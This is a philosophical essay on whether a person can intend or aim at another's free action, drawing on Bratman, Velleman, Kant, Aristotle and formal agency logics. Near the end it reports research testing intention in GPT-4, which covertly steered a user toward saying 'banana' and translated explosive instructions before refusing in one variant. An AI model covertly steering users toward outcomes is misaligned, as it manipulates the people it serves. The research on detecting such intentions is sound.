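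Predicting that he will tidy would not by itself make his tidying her goal. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adapts Margaret Gilbert's example of two people walking down Fifth Avenue together. A stranger walks beside them at about the same speed, and all three take account of one another to avoid colliding. The stranger may be looking for a way to delay the other two. He expects them to keep walking and plans his steps accordingly, but he would be pleased if they had to stop. As with the coasting driver, we learn whether someone has a goal or only an expectation by asking what she would do if things began to go differently.

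### Lifting the sofa

Velleman's objection concerns people who act together as equals. He says that a dean who asks what the philosophy department intends to do about a vacant post isn't asking about the separate intentions of its seventeen members. Each member can have a preference about the post, but none can intend to fill it in a particular way, because that is up to the department.

Velleman's simpler example is two people, here called Ann and Ben, lifting a sofa together. According to Velleman, an intention settles an issue, so they cannot share an intention just by each intending that they both lift the sofa. If Ann's intention settles that they will both lift it, it settles that Ben will, so she cannot also regard this as up to him. If she leaves it up to him, she has not settled that they will lift the sofa. The same problem applies to Ben's intention. Their two intentions would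 require "more discretion than there is to go around".

Velleman does not extend the objection to goals. Ann and Ben can both have the goal that the sofa leave the ground, because having a goal settles nothing and so takes no discretion away from anyone. He thinks shared goals are too unproblematic to be of much philosophical interest.

The sofa's leaving the ground is not an action of Ben's, and Ann might be just as happy with a hoist. But suppose Ben is recovering from a back injury, and Ann wants him to discover that he can lift things again. Now his lifting is her goal, and using a hoist would defeat it. Whether he lifts is still up to him, and Ann's new goal does not settle it any more than her goal of getting the sofa off the ground did. So even if Velleman's objection shows that Ann cannot *intend* what Ben freely does, it gives no reason to think she cannot have it as a goal.

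### How two people can settle one thing

Bratman answered the objection in *I Intend that We J* (1997) and again in his book *Shared Agency* (2014). He rejects the own-action condition: a father, for example, can intend that his son clean his room. But he takes seriously the demand that intentions settle things, so he has to show how Ann and Ben can each settle that they will lift the sofa.

His answer is that each intention depends on the other to persist. Ann will keep intending that they lift the sofa only as long as Ben does, and vice versa, and they both know this. In a set of lecture slides, Bratman gives three reasons why intentions might depend on each other in this way. The two people might see no point in the activity without each other (like Romeo and Juliet), they might be unable to manage it alone (like piano movers), or they might have exchanged assurances. In each case, Ann's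 intention helps to keep Ben's in place, and the two intentions together lead them to lift. Ann can therefore be confident that if she keeps her intention, they will lift the sofa, partly because of her. For the same reason, Ben can be confident of this about his own intention.

Two playing cards can lean against each other in a similar way, each keeping the pair standing only because the other does too. According to the lecture notes *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman*, Velleman's objection leaves out this mutual dependence. It assumes that Ann's intention settles whether they will lift, and that Ben's intention then cannot settle it too. If the intentions settle it together, at least one of these assumptions is false.

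Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that Ann can have this confidence while Ben still controls his own intentions. People often rely on each other's predictable responses in this way, even when they are not acting together. Suppose a woman goes next door to collect a parcel. She can't collect it unless her neighbour answers the bell and hands it over, and he is free to do neither. But she knows him and expects him to come to the door because she rang. It seems, then, that she can intend to collect the parcel and not only to ring the bell.

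The other person's freedom can also be part of what someone intends. Bratman says that if two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, each intends that they get there partly through the other's own intention to go. Throwing the other traveller into the boot of the car would not fulfil that intention. In his earlier paper, Bratman contrasts this with the "mafia sense" in which one person tells another that they are going for a walk. The gangster intends only that the two of them end up walking, whereas the travellers would count it as a failure if either had to be dragged. Each traveller also has a reason to help the other, for example with heavy luggage, because each intends the other's part in the journey.

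Velleman accepted Bratman's reply before his own paper appeared. He let the objection stand because Bratman had quoted and discussed it, but added a note saying he was "convinced that he [Bratman] has successfully refuted it". He kept a smaller complaint, that intentions about what "we" will do present the problem of shared discretion in a new form and do not themselves solve it. He agreed that Bratman had shown the problem could be solved in that form.

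The concession is impressive, but it covers only cases in which each person can be confident about the other. Núñez is not confident that his friends will come for drinks on Friday if he intends them to, so Bratman's reply doesn't help him. Núñez is surprised that Bratman requires this confidence, since Bratman's theory of individual intention allows people to intend things they don't expect to achieve. Bratman explains that he is looking only for sufficient conditions for a shared intention. He doesn't need to deny that intentions must settle things if he can describe people whose intentions do settle them.

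### "I will if you will"

Velleman's own solution, which he develops from Gilbert's work, uses conditional commitments. Ann says "I will if you will", and Ben says "Well, I will if you will". If each were waiting for the other to *lift*, the sofa would never move. So Velleman, following Gilbert, takes each to be waiting only for the other's commitment, as if they had said "I'm willing if you're willing". Each statement supplies the commitment that the other requires, and together they amount to "We will".

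For this to be an intention, the statements must also help get Ann and Ben to lift the sofa. Velleman compares them to someone in an armchair who is inclined to go out but too sluggish to get up, and who then announces, "I'm going out for a walk". Unless he now goes, he will have said something false, and he gets up because he dislikes that. Ann's and Ben's statements can move them to lift the sofa in the same way.

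Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, argues that conditional intentions of this kind settle nothing. If Ann's intention to lift is conditional on Ben's, and Ben's is conditional on hers, then hers is in effect conditional on itself, which leaves open whether she intends to lift.

A defender can move the condition into the content of the intention, so that Ann intends *that they lift, so long as Ben intends likewise*. She can have this intention whatever Ben intends, and if he does intend likewise, she can carry it out only by lifting. Roth replies that Ann can still escape any requirement to lift just by changing her mind, because Ben will drop his intention if she drops hers, and then the condition no longer holds. Roth compares her to someone who intends to hand over $1000 so long as he does not snap his fingers in the next minute, and who can therefore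 avoid paying whenever he likes. Someone who intends to go to the beach so long as it is sunny, by contrast, has committed himself to something, because he cannot control the sun.

This is a good objection to conditional states of mind, but it is less clear that it works against conditional promises or announcements. Ann can drop an intention, but she can't make it the case that she never said "I will if you will". Once Ben has answered, each has made the commitment the other was waiting for. If Ann then backs out, she will have spoken falsely, which is what the man in the armchair wanted to avoid. But a solution that relies on what people have said won't cover every case of acting together. Bratman mentions an audience whose members more or less spontaneously applaud an outstanding performance, without giving each other any assurance or signal beforehand.

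### Predicting a partner

Roth also criticises what he calls the Predictive Strategy, which he describes as "inspired by but not identical to" Bratman's view. On this strategy, Ann predicts that Ben will lift, rather than trying to control him, and the prediction allows her to form an intention about what they will both do. Roth objects that someone reasoning about what to do is, to some extent, unable to also take a predictor's view of what she will do. A prediction meant to make Ann's intention possible would then disrupt the reasoning that leads to it.

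*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, describes the two points of view that Roth has in mind. Suppose a father is playing cards with his small daughter. He can ask whether he *will* lose and look at his hand for the answer, or he can ask whether *to* lose and think about how much she would enjoy winning. Either answer gives him a view of his own future, but the first rests on evidence and the second on reasons for losing, and he would never decide anything if he looked only at the evidence.

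Ben will lift only if Ann does, so she can't predict outright that he will lift without also predicting that she will, which is what she is trying to decide. But she only needs to believe that *if* she goes on intending that they lift, Ben will do his part. This leaves her decision open, just as someone can believe that the room will get warm if she lights the stove without having decided whether to light it. Bratman's reply to Velleman uses only a conditional belief of this kind, so it seems to avoid this version of the worry.

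Another problem is that Ann shouldn't think of Ben as she thinks of a stove. Roth asks whether an intention about what both people will do can respect the other person's autonomy, and he thinks partners can relate to each other in a better way than by prediction. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, holds that people who act together must be able to act directly on each other's intentions, much as they act on their own. A woman who decided on Monday to see the dentist treats the matter as decided on Tuesday and looks for her coat, without studying her past behaviour to estimate whether she will go. Similarly, if Ben says "through the garden door", Ann can simply start backing towards it. In his later paper, Roth explains this as an entitlement to rely on a partner's practical judgement, together with the partner's authority, sometimes, to settle what one is to do.

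This seems true of people who happily carry a sofa together. But it does not show that someone who only predicts another person's free action can't have that action as a goal. An advertiser predicts how customers will respond to a poster, and his goal is that they buy the soap. We might object to how he thinks about them, but part of our objection would be that he is aiming at what they do.

### Beating a stronger player

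A defender of a limit on intentions might appeal to control instead of settling. On the control condition, people can intend only what they believe they can control. This can't mean control over everything an end requires, since, as Núñez points out, he can intend to go to San Francisco by train although he has no control over whether the train comes. He therefore takes the condition to require that a person believe, given what she expects from the rest of the world, that if she intended the end, it would come about at least partly because she intended it. The train passenger believes this about his journey. Núñez does not believe it about Friday's drinks, so the condition would rule out his intention.

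In his counterexample, which is about his own action, he intends to beat someone at chess although he believes his opponent is a much better player. He does not believe that he would win if he intended to. But he cares so much about winning, and loses so little by playing, that it makes sense to adopt winning as an end anyway. He can then have the same three dispositions towards winning as towards Friday's drinks, so on his account he intends to win.

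If so, a lack of control does not rule out an intention to do something oneself. Núñez had already argued that an end can be intended even if it consists in what other people do. He finds it hard to see why an intended end could not have both features, being beyond one's control and consisting in other people's actions. This is a reasonable challenge rather than a proof, since the two features together might rule out intending an end even if neither does so alone.

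Some philosophers will also reject the chess example, because they think people can intend to do only what they believe they will do. Núñez admits that he has no further reply to them. According to the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, few philosophers of action would say that people intend to win a lottery if they thought their chances were about one in a million, however much they want to win. Núñez could answer that a lottery player has nothing to do after buying a ticket, whereas a chess player chooses every move. But a beginner facing a world champion also chooses every move, and his chances may be no better than the lottery player's. It sounds more natural to say that he intends to play as well as he can, or to try to win.

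Even then his *goal* is to win. He gives up a pawn because he hopes to trap the queen, and he would not be satisfied with losing elegantly. Velleman's academic likewise has the goal of getting the fellowship, although the committee will decide who gets it. So whether or not the control condition holds for intentions, it does not hold for goals.

### Four ways to settle a question

Núñez agrees with Velleman that intentions settle questions, but disagrees about which ones. He distinguishes four things someone might have to do or believe in order to intend an action.

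| To intend an action, a person must | Núñez's objection |
|---|---|
| Make it the case that she does it | Intentions sometimes fail |
| Believe that she will do it | She can have decided what to do while doubting that she will manage it |
| Believe that she can make it the case that she does it | This is the control condition, and the chess player is a counterexample |
| Believe that she can make up her mind whether to do it | She may wrongly think she is too ambivalent to decide, and infants and animals may have intentions without any beliefs about making up their minds |

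The last requirement would be especially difficult to meet in joint action. If intending to lift required Ann to believe that she could make up her own mind, then intending that they both lift might require her to believe that she could make up Ben's mind too. Núñez replies that she does not need the belief even in her own case. He thinks the settle condition then requires only that someone who intends an end has settled on pursuing it. This is true, but settling on pursuing an end is just what intending it is, and the person aiming at Friday's drinks has certainly done that.

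*Prediction and Decision* claims that the question *whether to* do something is not about anyone, so nobody can ask it about another person. This may seem to help the other side. A mother can wonder whether her son will tidy his bedroom, but only he can settle whether to tidy it by forming an intention to do so. The practical question she can settle seems to be whether to pursue his tidying, and pursuing it is something for her to do.

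A defender of the own-action condition might welcome this answer, but it fits Ferrero's distinction between content and execution just as well. The mother has committed only herself, and her commitment is to get her son to tidy. Her reasons suggest the same. She may think he would feel better in a tidy room and ought to learn to look after it. These are reasons for *him* to tidy, and they count in favour of asking him only because asking might work.

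Velleman need not accept Núñez's weak version of the condition, because he thinks an intention also represents its object as going to happen, whereas being settled on pursuing something does not.

### Kant on other people's perfection

Immanuel Kant seems to restrict ends themselves, and not only intentions. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he holds that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness. He denies that we could instead have a duty to pursue our own happiness and other people's perfection. Everyone already wants to be happy, so nobody needs a duty to want it. Kant says that a person's perfection consists in his being able to set his own ends according to his own idea of duty, which only he can do. Kant thinks it would therefore be a contradiction to make another person's perfection my end and regard myself as obliged to promote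 it.

This is plausible as a claim about duty, since nobody can have a duty to do what only someone else can do. But it does not follow that one person can't have another's perfection as a goal. Only the son can tidy his room by his own work, but his mother can still aim for him to do so. Kant's argument would rule out the son's perfection as her goal only if a goal had to be something she does herself, and Kant gives no separate argument for that.

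Other passages in the same book are hard to understand if people cannot have such goals. Kant accepts a duty not to tempt people into doing things that would later trouble their consciences. Near the end, he explains how to teach virtue and gives a sample conversation in which a teacher's questions draw the answers out of the pupil's own reason. A teacher who follows this advice chooses her questions so that the pupil will come to set good ends for himself, and it is hard to see what else her goal could be.

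A better point, close to Kant's, is that when a goal includes someone else's free choice, this restricts the means that can achieve it. A teacher who wants her pupil to choose his ends for himself can't achieve this by frightening him into behaving well. Similarly, a man who wants a woman to marry him because she loves him can't achieve this by threatening her, but he can propose and try to be good company. The same restriction is why Bratman's travellers cannot force each other into the boot of the car.

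### Aristotle on what friends do for us

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about how to reach an end by working back from it to something they can do now. If they need money, for example, and cannot get any, they give up. If what they need is possible, they set about it. He counts as possible whatever could come about through us, and adds that what our friends do comes about through us in a way, because its origin is in us.

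Suppose a man needs a hundred drachmas for a ship's passage. He has ten, but his friend would lend him the rest if he asked. By Aristotle's reasoning, he should not give up the voyage. The loan is his friend's action, but it would begin with the man's request, so he can count on it in his plan. The qualification "in a way" is important because Aristotle also thinks that people are the origins of their own actions, so the lending also starts with the friend, who could say no.

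Kant and Aristotle need not disagree about this loan. Only the friend can decide to lend the money, but the traveller who asked may have led him to that decision. Aristotle's remark covers only help wanted as a means, since the traveller would be just as happy to find ninety drachmas in the road, and only help from friends, which people can usually count on. It does not settle whether the traveller could aim at his friend's *generosity*, as he might if the two had quarrelled and he wanted a sign that the quarrel was over. To settle that, we have to look at what guides him. If he turned down a moneylender's offer so that he could ask his friend, he would be guided by more than the ninety drachmas.

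### Acting through someone else

If what our friends do comes about through us, we might conclude that their actions are partly ours. Lawyers have a maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. A defender of the own-action condition could use this maxim to explain away all these cases, by saying that a mother who aims at her son's tidying the room aims at tidying it through him.

But having someone's action as a goal is different from being an agent of that action. Suppose a collector authorises a dealer to bid for a painting at an auction, and he wins it while she is asleep. She has still bought the painting, because the dealer acted as her proxy and his bid therefore counts as hers. Ludwig's absent husband became a seller of the car in a similar way, by agreeing to let his wife sell it.

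Now suppose a second collector wants the painting to go to anyone except his old rival. He learns that the dealer is looking for something to buy, so he makes sure a catalogue reaches her. He watches the auction anxiously and is delighted when she bids. Her bid was his goal, and he did a lot to bring it about. But he has bought nothing and owes nothing, because she was not bidding on his behalf.

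A person can also buy something through an agent without the agent's action having been one of her goals. If the first collector had told the dealer to buy whatever the dealer thought best, the collector might have come home to a painting she had never wanted. She would still have bought it and would have to pay for it, although the dealer's bid for that painting had never been one of her goals.

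## How do formal theories of agency represent such goals?

When the collector sent the dealer a catalogue, his goal was for her to bid. Anyone writing a formal theory of agency has to decide whether to allow goals that consist of another agent's action, because a formula has to specify exactly who does what. Logicians and computer scientists have made different choices, partly because some wanted to specify artificial agents and others wanted a logic of action or a test of moral responsibility.

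### Goals that persist

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, offer principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and as a rough theory of human action. They define intention by way of a simpler attitude, the *persistent goal*:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here *x* is an agent and *p* is a state of affairs. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some time. GOAL(x, q) means that q is true in every future x has chosen, and BEL(x, q) means that x believes q. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and □ mean "not", "and", "or" and "always", and BEFORE(q, r) means that r does not come true unless q has come true first. So x wants p to come about, believes that p is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

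This definition leaves open who has to bring p about. A mother can have the persistent goal that her son tidy his room himself. She can drop it when she finds that he has done so unprompted, or that he no longer can because he has moved out with his things. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent who gives up a goal only for such reasons as "fanatically committed". Most mothers would also give up if the arguments became too unpleasant. Cohen and Levesque allow for this with a relativised version of the definition, in which x may also drop the goal if she stops believing that some further condition holds. That condition can concern another person's intentions. For example, Ann's goal of lifting the sofa can last only while she believes that Ben intends to lift it too, the kind of dependence Bratman relied on.

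A persistent goal differs somewhat from an ordinary goal. Since x must believe that p is false, a woman in a warm room cannot have the persistent goal that it be warm, although she can have the goal that it still be warm at ten o'clock. Velleman's academic could not have both of her posts as persistent goals either, because x can choose only futures that she thinks possible. But the definition does not require x to be able to do anything about p. It covers when she would give up the goal, but not what she does until then, so even a stubborn wish for sunshine could qualify.

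Cohen and Levesque do require action for an intention. If we leave out a clause about what x believes and wants beforehand, their definition of intending a state of affairs is:

INTEND(x, p) = P-GOAL(x, ∃e DONE(x, e; p?))

The sign ∃e means "there is some event, or series of events, e". DONE(x, e; p?) means that x has just done e and p now holds. To intend p is therefore to have the persistent goal of having done something after which p holds.

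This nearly formalizes the piggy-back thesis, but Núñez's general is a problem for it too. All afternoon he has the persistent goal that his troops march. But the formula requires p to hold as soon as x's own contribution ends, and he gave his order a day before the march. We could extend his contribution by counting his waiting as something he does, but this seems artificial if he spends the night asleep. The formula also requires only that events occur in a certain order, not that p holds *because of* what x did.

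### Intending to and intending that

In the 1990s Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a theory of how people and computers can plan together, and they gave it two kinds of intention:

Int.To(G, α, T₁, T₂, C)

Int.Th(G, p, T₁, T₂, C)

Both formulas describe an agent G who has an intention at time T₁ in a context C. Int.To means that G intends *to* do the action α at time T₂, and Int.Th means that G intends *that* the proposition p hold at T₂.

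Someone who intends to do α must believe that she can do it, and she works out how. Someone who intends that p hold need not be able to bring it about herself, but she must avoid intentions that conflict with p, and if p is in danger and she could help, she considers helping. Suppose two people are cooking dinner, and the one making the starter intends that the other be able to make the main course. She leaves him the big pan and thinks about fetching garlic if he runs out, but she doesn't intend to make the main course herself. Her attitude is much like Núñez's attitude to Friday's drinks. Grosz and Kraus need this kind of intention because a shared plan would fail if each person cared only about her own tasks.

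Rodenhäuser, in *Intentions in Interaction*, also distinguishes intentions to act from intentions to achieve a state of affairs, and he formalises intentions to act. Their content is a set of events, which makes his formal theory similar to the Do-ables View. But these intentions can still refer to other people's actions. For example, Jane intends to shout until the rescue team finds her. He writes this as (⊤, shout, find), where ⊤ means that she can start under any conditions, "shout" is what she does, and "find" is the condition for stopping. Only the shouting is Jane's action, but the team's finding her explains why she shouts again if nobody comes and stops when somebody does.

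### Seeing to it

*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) uses a logic that describes what people's choices guarantee and mostly leaves their intentions aside. Its basic formula is [α stit: Q], where α is now an agent, Q is a sentence, and "stit" stands for "sees to it that". In this logic, time branches from one past into many possible futures, and an agent's choice rules some of those futures out. The formula is true if an earlier choice by α guaranteed Q whatever else happened, and Q was not inevitable before that choice. By this definition, a woman can see to it that her arm is up. Nobody can see to it that two and two make four, because that was inevitable before any choice.

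Belnap and Perloff's *restricted complement thesis* is that orders and statements of obligation must be about something that an agent sees to. In one of their examples from *The Three Musketeers*, d'Artagnan receives a letter telling him to be in Saint-Cloud at ten. They take its content to be that he sees to it that he is there, written [d'Artagnan stit: d'Artagnan is in Saint-Cloud], although the letter seems to be about where he will be. In other work they extend the thesis to statements of intention, which amounts to a form of the own-action condition. Belnap notes that Davidson similarly suggested the form "it was intentional of x that p", where p must be a statement that the agent did something.

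The thesis is plausible for orders, because an order has to give somebody something to do, but it does not follow that intentions work the same way. The woman writing to d'Artagnan has to tell him what to do, but she can be guided by her own aim that he be there.

The same logic gives an exact account of refraining. D'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell his old yellow horse. It would be too weak to read this as ¬[d'Artagnan stit: d'Artagnan sells the horse], because that is true of d'Artagnan when he is asleep. Belnap and Perloff read it as:

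[d'Artagnan stit: ¬[d'Artagnan stit: d'Artagnan sells the horse]]

He is to see to it that he does not see to the sale. Given a simplifying assumption about sequences of choices, it follows that someone who refrains from refraining from doing something does it.

This suits a defender of the own-action condition, who can now treat a man's goal of not smoking as a goal about what he sees to. But the definition also covers many omissions that are not goals. Jack could have watered your plants, and by going skiing he guaranteed that he would not. By the definition, he refrained from watering them just as the gardener refrained from watering her weed, although only the gardener wanted a plant to die.

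### Can one person guarantee what another does?

Suppose a mother and her son choose independently, so that each of her options is compatible with each of his. Can she see to it that he sees to it that his room is tidy? In symbols, can [m stit: [s stit: p]] be true, where m is the mother, s is the son and p is the proposition that his room is tidy?

Belnap and Perloff picture independent choices as a grid, an image they take from John von Neumann. She picks a row, he picks a column, and what happens depends on the square where they cross. Independence means that something can happen in every square. The proof then takes four steps:

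1. Suppose that her row guarantees that he sees to it that p. Then he sees to it that p in every square of her row.
2. He sees to it that p only if his column guarantees p, which means that p holds all the way down that column, in the rows she did not pick as well as in hers.
3. Her row crosses every column, so every column guarantees p.
4. Therefore p holds in every square of the grid.

So the room would be tidy whatever either of them chose. Since Belnap and Perloff say that nobody sees to what was inevitable, they conclude that the formula can never be true. In a logic without that requirement, it could be true only if p was already settled.

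Letting the son choose later does not help. If he can still leave the room untidy after his mother has asked him, her request did not guarantee that he would tidy it. If he can't, he has no choice left, so he does not see to it that the room is tidy. She can, however, see to it that he does *not* tidy it, by locking the door. Belnap and Perloff's example is a count who kidnaps Madame Bonacieux to make sure she misses a rendezvous.

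They accept that in everyday language people see to it that others act, so they look for something other than the action itself that a person might be guaranteeing. Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to fetch her diamond tags, which guarantees that he has an obligation to fetch them. Cardinal Richelieu makes Monsieur Bonacieux choose between spying on his wife and going back to his cell, which guarantees that he will do one or the other. Kitty, a maid, behaves provocatively towards d'Artagnan, which guarantees that he will very probably seduce her.

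These accounts describe well what each person guarantees, but not what each person wants. If d'Artagnan had lost the diamonds at sea, the queen would still have created his obligation, but she would have kept looking for a way to get her diamonds back. The cardinal wants Bonacieux to spy, but guarantees only that he will either spy or go to his cell. The proof limits what people can guarantee, but they can still aim at more than that, because a goal only has to guide what someone does. The mother can be guided by the goal of her son's tidying while he is still free to refuse. Velleman says that intentions settle questions, and if settling a question meant guaranteeing the answer, the proof would limit intentions too.

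The proof creates a problem for combining this logic with the own-action condition. The mother's intention that her son tidy his own room would have to be an intention to see to it that he sees to it that the room is tidy, which she cannot possibly carry out. If we say instead that she intends to make his tidying very probable, then once she has done that, she has done everything she intended even if he stays in bed all day, contrary to what she would think.

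Belnap and Perloff can describe Ann and Ben lifting the sofa more directly, by writing [{Ann, Ben} stit: the sofa is off the ground] when their two choices together guarantee the result. A stricter version also requires that each member's choice be needed for that guarantee. If the sofa is too heavy for one person, neither Ann's choice to lift nor Ben's guarantees that it leaves the ground, but the two choices together do.

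### The fixed-outcome test

Guarantees are rare, and most people who pursue a goal are trying to improve its chances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a theory that includes chances and costs. Their idea is that a person intends to affect an outcome by an act if she would have done at least as well by acting otherwise, had the outcome been fixed just as her act makes it. In simplified notation, she intends to affect the outcome O by doing *a* if:

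EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O fixed as a makes it), for a′ in REF(a)

EU is expected utility, the value of an act's possible results weighted by how likely she thinks they are. REF(a) is a *reference set* of other acts to compare with a, a′ is any act in that set, and "max" means we take the best of them. O must also contain nothing unnecessary, so if we fix only part of it, a must still be better than every act in the reference set.

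Suppose that a woman assigns a value of 10 to her friend coming on Friday and a value of −1 to asking him. Asking raises the chance that he comes from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected value of asking is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 and that of staying silent is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she asks. If the chance were 0.6 whether or not she asked, staying silent would have an expected value of 6 and she would have no reason to ask. She therefore asks in order to affect whether he comes. The fact that coming is his action, not hers, makes no difference to the calculation.

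Now suppose he hates being pressed, so the chance is 0.6 if she says nothing and 0.3 if she asks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people often compare their actions with a default such as doing nothing. But here we are testing silence, so the reference set has to contain asking instead. The table shows this case, a variation on it, and a case about the weather.

| What she does | Outcome tested | Value of doing it | Value of the alternative | Value of the alternative with the outcome fixed | Does she intend to affect the outcome? |
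|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, at a cost of 1 | Whether he comes | 5 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Says nothing, when asking would cost 1 | Whether he comes | 6 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Says nothing, when asking would be a pleasure worth 1 | Whether he comes | 6 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Packs a picnic | Whether it is sunny | 6.8 | 6 | 6 | No |

The test's verdict is doubtful for the woman who says nothing when asking would take effort. Silence is both her easiest option and the best way to get her friend to come, so she may be keeping quiet to bring him there or out of laziness. The test cannot be used to distinguish these motives, because it detects only the outcomes for which she gives something up. The same problem arises with the gardener if watering the weed would have been a nuisance.

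We can do better by testing a whole strategy, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their framework allows. Suppose the woman keeps quiet but is ready to have the friend's sister drop a hint if he seems to have forgotten. There is a 0.2 chance that she will need the hint, using it lowers her utility by 1, and the strategy raises his overall chance of coming to 0.8. The strategy is worth 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, whereas plain silence is worth 6. If his chance of coming were fixed at 0.8 either way, plain silence would be worth 8 and she would prefer it, so she does intend to affect whether he comes. Her readiness to intervene reveals her goal, as with the coasting driver.

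In the picnic example, a sunny day is worth 10 and has a 0.6 chance of happening whatever the agent does. Packing subtracts 1, and a picnic in the sun adds 3. Holding the weather fixed at whatever it would be if she packed changes nothing, because packing does not affect the weather. The weather would therefore be superfluous in any set of outcomes we fix, so no act of hers can count as intended to affect it. She does intend to affect whether she has a picnic.

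The choice of reference set can also change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can take a job that will impress his girlfriend or an equally well-paid one that will please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job he intends only to impress her. This seems acceptable, since we also explain people's choices by comparing them with particular alternatives.

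### Making a difference in particular circumstances

The test shows only that the woman intends to affect *whether* her friend comes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that she intends to bring about the possible result she values most, which is that he comes. They admit that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the chances are low, as with a lottery ticket.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) find a mistake in this addition. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its largest gain, although it cannot make him fall asleep. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends to keep him watching only when he is asleep, when it should imply that the algorithm intends this only when he is awake.

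Their own definition applies the test to particular circumstances. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the friend would come anyway, a 0.3 chance that he would come only if asked, and a 0.4 chance that he would stay away regardless. If we fix his coming only where he needs asking, not asking is already worth 6. Fixing it where he would come anyway adds nothing. So if he needed to be asked, the woman intentionally causes him to come, but if he was coming anyway, her goal came about without her help.

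Ward and colleagues also propose a version for observers who cannot see an agent's beliefs or values. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. In one example, the researchers told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana himself, but continued if he suggested an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", which only the user could do.

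The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, so it changed more than the outcome the researchers meant to hold fixed.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if it lies on a causal path of this form:

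D → O → U

In the path D → O → U, D is the agent's decision, O is the outcome, U is something she values, and the arrows stand for influence, which may pass through further steps. The path has to exist in the world as she believes it to be, so a driver who does not know that his steering has jammed can still intend to reach the bottom of the hill. For any such path, some choice of values and probabilities provably makes the outcome intended. O can therefore be another person's free choice. If a mother cares only that her son does the work, the path runs from her request through his tidying to what she values, and the tidy room is a side effect. O cannot be the weather, because no path leads to it from anything she decides.

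## Where does a goal end and a wish begin?

Many people want today to be sunny, though nothing anyone decides this morning will change the weather. It seems wrong to call the sunshine a goal for someone who only looks at the sky and hopes. If other people's free actions can be goals, the reason can't be that the sunshine would not be the agent's own doing. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain what such a wish lacks that a goal has.

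### Wishing for immortality and wishing for health

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wish from choice by what each can be about. People can wish for impossible things, such as living for ever, but anyone who claimed to have chosen this would seem silly. They can also wish for possible things they could not bring about themselves, such as a particular actor or athlete winning a competition. They choose only what they think they could bring about themselves. Aristotle adds that sensible people do not deliberate about the solstices, droughts and rains, or the lucky discovery of treasure. A Spartan does not even deliberate about the best constitution for the Scythians, because he has no say in it.

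The athlete example assumes that the spectator can't help. A man able to bribe the judges could easily have an actor's victory as his goal. Even an honest member of the audience may have had some influence, since Plato complained in the *Laws* about judges who gave way to the noise of the crowd. So the same victory can be a goal for one person and only a wish for another, depending on what each thinks he can do to bring it about.

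Aristotle says that we also wish to be healthy, and choose the acts that will make us healthy. Velleman matches Aristotle's wish with having a goal. This works well for the health of a man who takes a walk every day, but not for immortality or the athlete's victory, because nobody in the examples is doing anything to bring those about. So, as I have been using the words, some of what Aristotle calls wishes are goals and others are only wishes.

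Wishes for things beyond our reach can still affect how we act. In *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, Brown argues that, for Aristotle, people can choose virtuously only if they also wish for some goods that they cannot choose, because virtue consists partly in appreciating what is valuable. Brown also takes Aristotle to hold that people become less able to choose virtuously when they do not get what they wish for. This seems plausible, since a mother whose child has died may find it hard to be generous or patient for years. Her wish that the child had lived affects nearly everything she does, but she does none of it in order to make that true.

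According to Immanuel Kant's *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, a person whose desire is active is choosing if she is conscious that her action can produce what she desires, and only wishing if she is not.

A person could fail to be conscious of a power to bring about what she desires because she believes she has no such power, or just because she is unsure. Núñez is not conscious of a power to get his friends to the pub on Friday, so on a strict reading of the distinction between goals and wishes, he only wishes for the evening, even as he sends the invitations. A footnote in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790) gives a reason to avoid this reading. Kant remarks that if people had to make sure their powers were sufficient before using them, most of those powers would go unused, since we usually find out what we can do by trying. He was explaining why people strain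 after things they know they cannot have, such as undoing the past, but the remark applies even better to someone who is learning to swim and doesn't yet know whether she will stay afloat.

### Idle wishes and active hopes

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She thought that a person with an idle wish does nothing to fulfil it, whether or not he could. A man might wish that he spoke Italian and never open a grammar book. His idleness shows only that speaking Italian is not yet his goal, since he could start learning tomorrow and it would then be one. To find a limit on what *can* be a goal, we need cases in which a person sees nothing she could do to fulfil her wish.

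On the usual definition, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. People can hope for something whether or not they are pursuing it, so hope is not a halfway stage between wishing and having a goal. For example, an archer who has just released an arrow hopes that it will hit the target, which was her goal. A passer-by who likes her hopes for the same thing, though he had no part in the shot.

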